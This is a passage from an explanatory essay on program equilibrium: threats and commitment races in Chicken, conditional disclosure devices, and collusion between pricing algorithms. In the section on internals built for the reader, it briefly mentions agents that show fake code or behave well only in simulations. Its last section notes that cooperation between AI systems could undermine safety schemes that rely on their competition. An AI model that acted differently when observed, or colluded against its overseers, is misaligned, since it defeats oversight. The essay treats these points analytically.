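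In Chicken, a program can make this kind of threat by swerving only if it can prove that the other program swerves. This program is DUPOC with "swerve" in place of "cooperate", so with a large enough limit on proof length it swerves against a copy of itself, and both earn 3. Against a program that always goes straight, it goes straight too, so the two crash and both earn 0. A designer who expects to face it therefore does better by submitting a program that swerves. The threat fails if the other designer has already submitted a program that always goes straight.

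Threats can also enforce unequal terms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's program might cooperate 40% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and otherwise defect. If B reads A's program before choosing its own, it does best to always cooperate, which earns it 1.2 points instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, while A earns 4.2. A would have no reason to make this demand if it expected B to choose without reading. B may therefore prefer to be visibly unable to read A's program, or to make its own demand first.

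This gives both sides a reason to commit before they learn what the other has done. The situation is called a commitment race. Suppose each designer in Chicken either commits at once to going straight or waits, and if both wait, both end up swerving. Committing earns 4 if the other designer waits and 0 if the other also commits. Waiting earns 3 if the other also waits and 2 if the other commits. These are the payoffs of Chicken, so the race only moves the same problem to an earlier time.

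*Boomerang* proposes resolving some commitment races by adding a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what others have decided. Two drivers who both announced that they would go straight could then back down. The delay works only if everyone adopts it, because an agent that can bind itself by other means can still commit first.

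Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. This requires a schedule in which no player gains by stopping partway. Such a schedule doesn't always exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard in general.

Another approach is to make conflicts less harmful when they happen. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), two parties to a dispute over a seaway agree to play a "token" version of part of their game, in which a payoff of v becomes 0.6v + 2. In our version of Chicken, the same formula would raise the payoff from a crash from 0 points each to 2 and improve every other outcome. It would also leave each player's preferences among the outcomes unchanged, so we can reasonably expect the players to choose as they would have before. The parties only need a way to verify afterwards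 that everyone kept the agreement, and courts can often do this. But someone has to find token outcomes with suitable payoffs, and the agreement doesn't determine who swerves.

### Disclosing private information on conditions

An agent can be worse off just because it is *able* to prove something about itself. Suppose a buyer values a product at $1, $2 or $3, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. A seller with no costs does best by charging $2, so a buyer who values the product at $3 saves $1. If buyers can prove their valuations, the seller may take silence as a sign that the buyer values the product at $3, and charge that. Buyers with lower valuations then gain nothing by staying silent and may as well reveal them, so the seller charges each buyer what the product is worth to them.

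The old equilibrium, in which nobody discloses anything, still exists. For games like this, where one side would rather keep the other uninformed, *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) proves that the ability to disclose evidence can leave the informed player worse off in some equilibria. But the paper also proves that this player can achieve virtually any payoff it could have achieved by committing in advance to a rule for what to reveal.

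Hiding information can leave both sides worse off. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers a division, and the countries go to war if country 2 rejects it. For illustration, suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2's army is strong.

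A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2. Country 1 does best by offering 0.2, which gives it 0.68 on average, compared with 0.4 if it offers 0.6. A strong country 2 rejects the offer of 0.2 and goes to war, which leaves country 1 with 0.2 on average. Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. If country 2 would lose more from such an attack than it gains by avoiding war, it refuses the inspection.

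DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a device that reads the other devices and then determines what to disclose and to whom. Country 2's device could be built to reveal everything only if country 1's device is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering a strong opponent 0.65. Both countries then do better than they would in a war. A weak country 2 can't claim to be strong, because its device can disclose only the truth.

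They prove a folk theorem for these games. Players can achieve any feasible payoffs in equilibrium if each player, whatever its private information, gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their own information. This includes efficient outcomes that are impossible when players can only make unverified claims about themselves.

The devices in the proof recognise one another by identity, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more tolerant program, based on FairBot, that simulates the others to see whether they disclose and comply. With a small probability ε, it discloses or complies without checking everything first, and a shared random signal makes all the programs do this together. A player who deviates can therefore gain, but by at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is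 0.01 and 23% if ε is 0.1.

The scheme requires reliable commitments, proof that the disclosed program is the one that runs, and a way to show a program without exposing the secrets stored with it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or putting copies of the agents in a sealed box where they can inspect each other fully. The box would output only the decisions of their devices, and would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out information that another agent's device had refused to disclose. A similar separation could protect the password in the joint business. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that, when they wrote, neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency or ability to make commitments. They add that independently trained agents might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

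### Internals built for the reader

If others respond to an agent's internals, its designer has a reason to choose those internals for their effect on readers. Some of these choices are deceptive, such as showing fake code or making the agent behave well only in simulations. Where it is possible to verify the code or make simulations undetectable, doing so can counter these deceptions.

A designer can also influence readers without deceiving anyone. Suppose the designer of a driver in Chicken builds it to dislike swerving more than crashing. A reader that always best-responds sees that the driver will go straight, and swerves. The designer earns 4, although the designer's own preferences haven't changed. Checking the code doesn't help the reader, because the driver has the preferences its code shows.

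If both designers do this, their drivers crash. Designers would have no reason to build in such preferences if the reader refused to give way to them, but this refusal is the same kind of threat as before and carries the same risk. A reader that punished only preferences installed for strategic reasons would have to know why the designer chose them, which may not be clear from the code.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

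The folk theorems cover only the players' payoffs. If two firms play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperate" means charging a high price, and both use CliqueBots, they form a stable price-fixing agreement at their customers' expense. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention collusion between pricing algorithms as a case where cooperation is unwelcome. They also note that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems, which cooperation could undermine.

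One remedy is to make the agents harder for each other to read, for example by ensuring that every program has a lookalike that always defects. But this would also prevent cooperation that benefits everyone. It also may not stop firms that meet repeatedly from colluding, because they can respond to each other's past prices instead.
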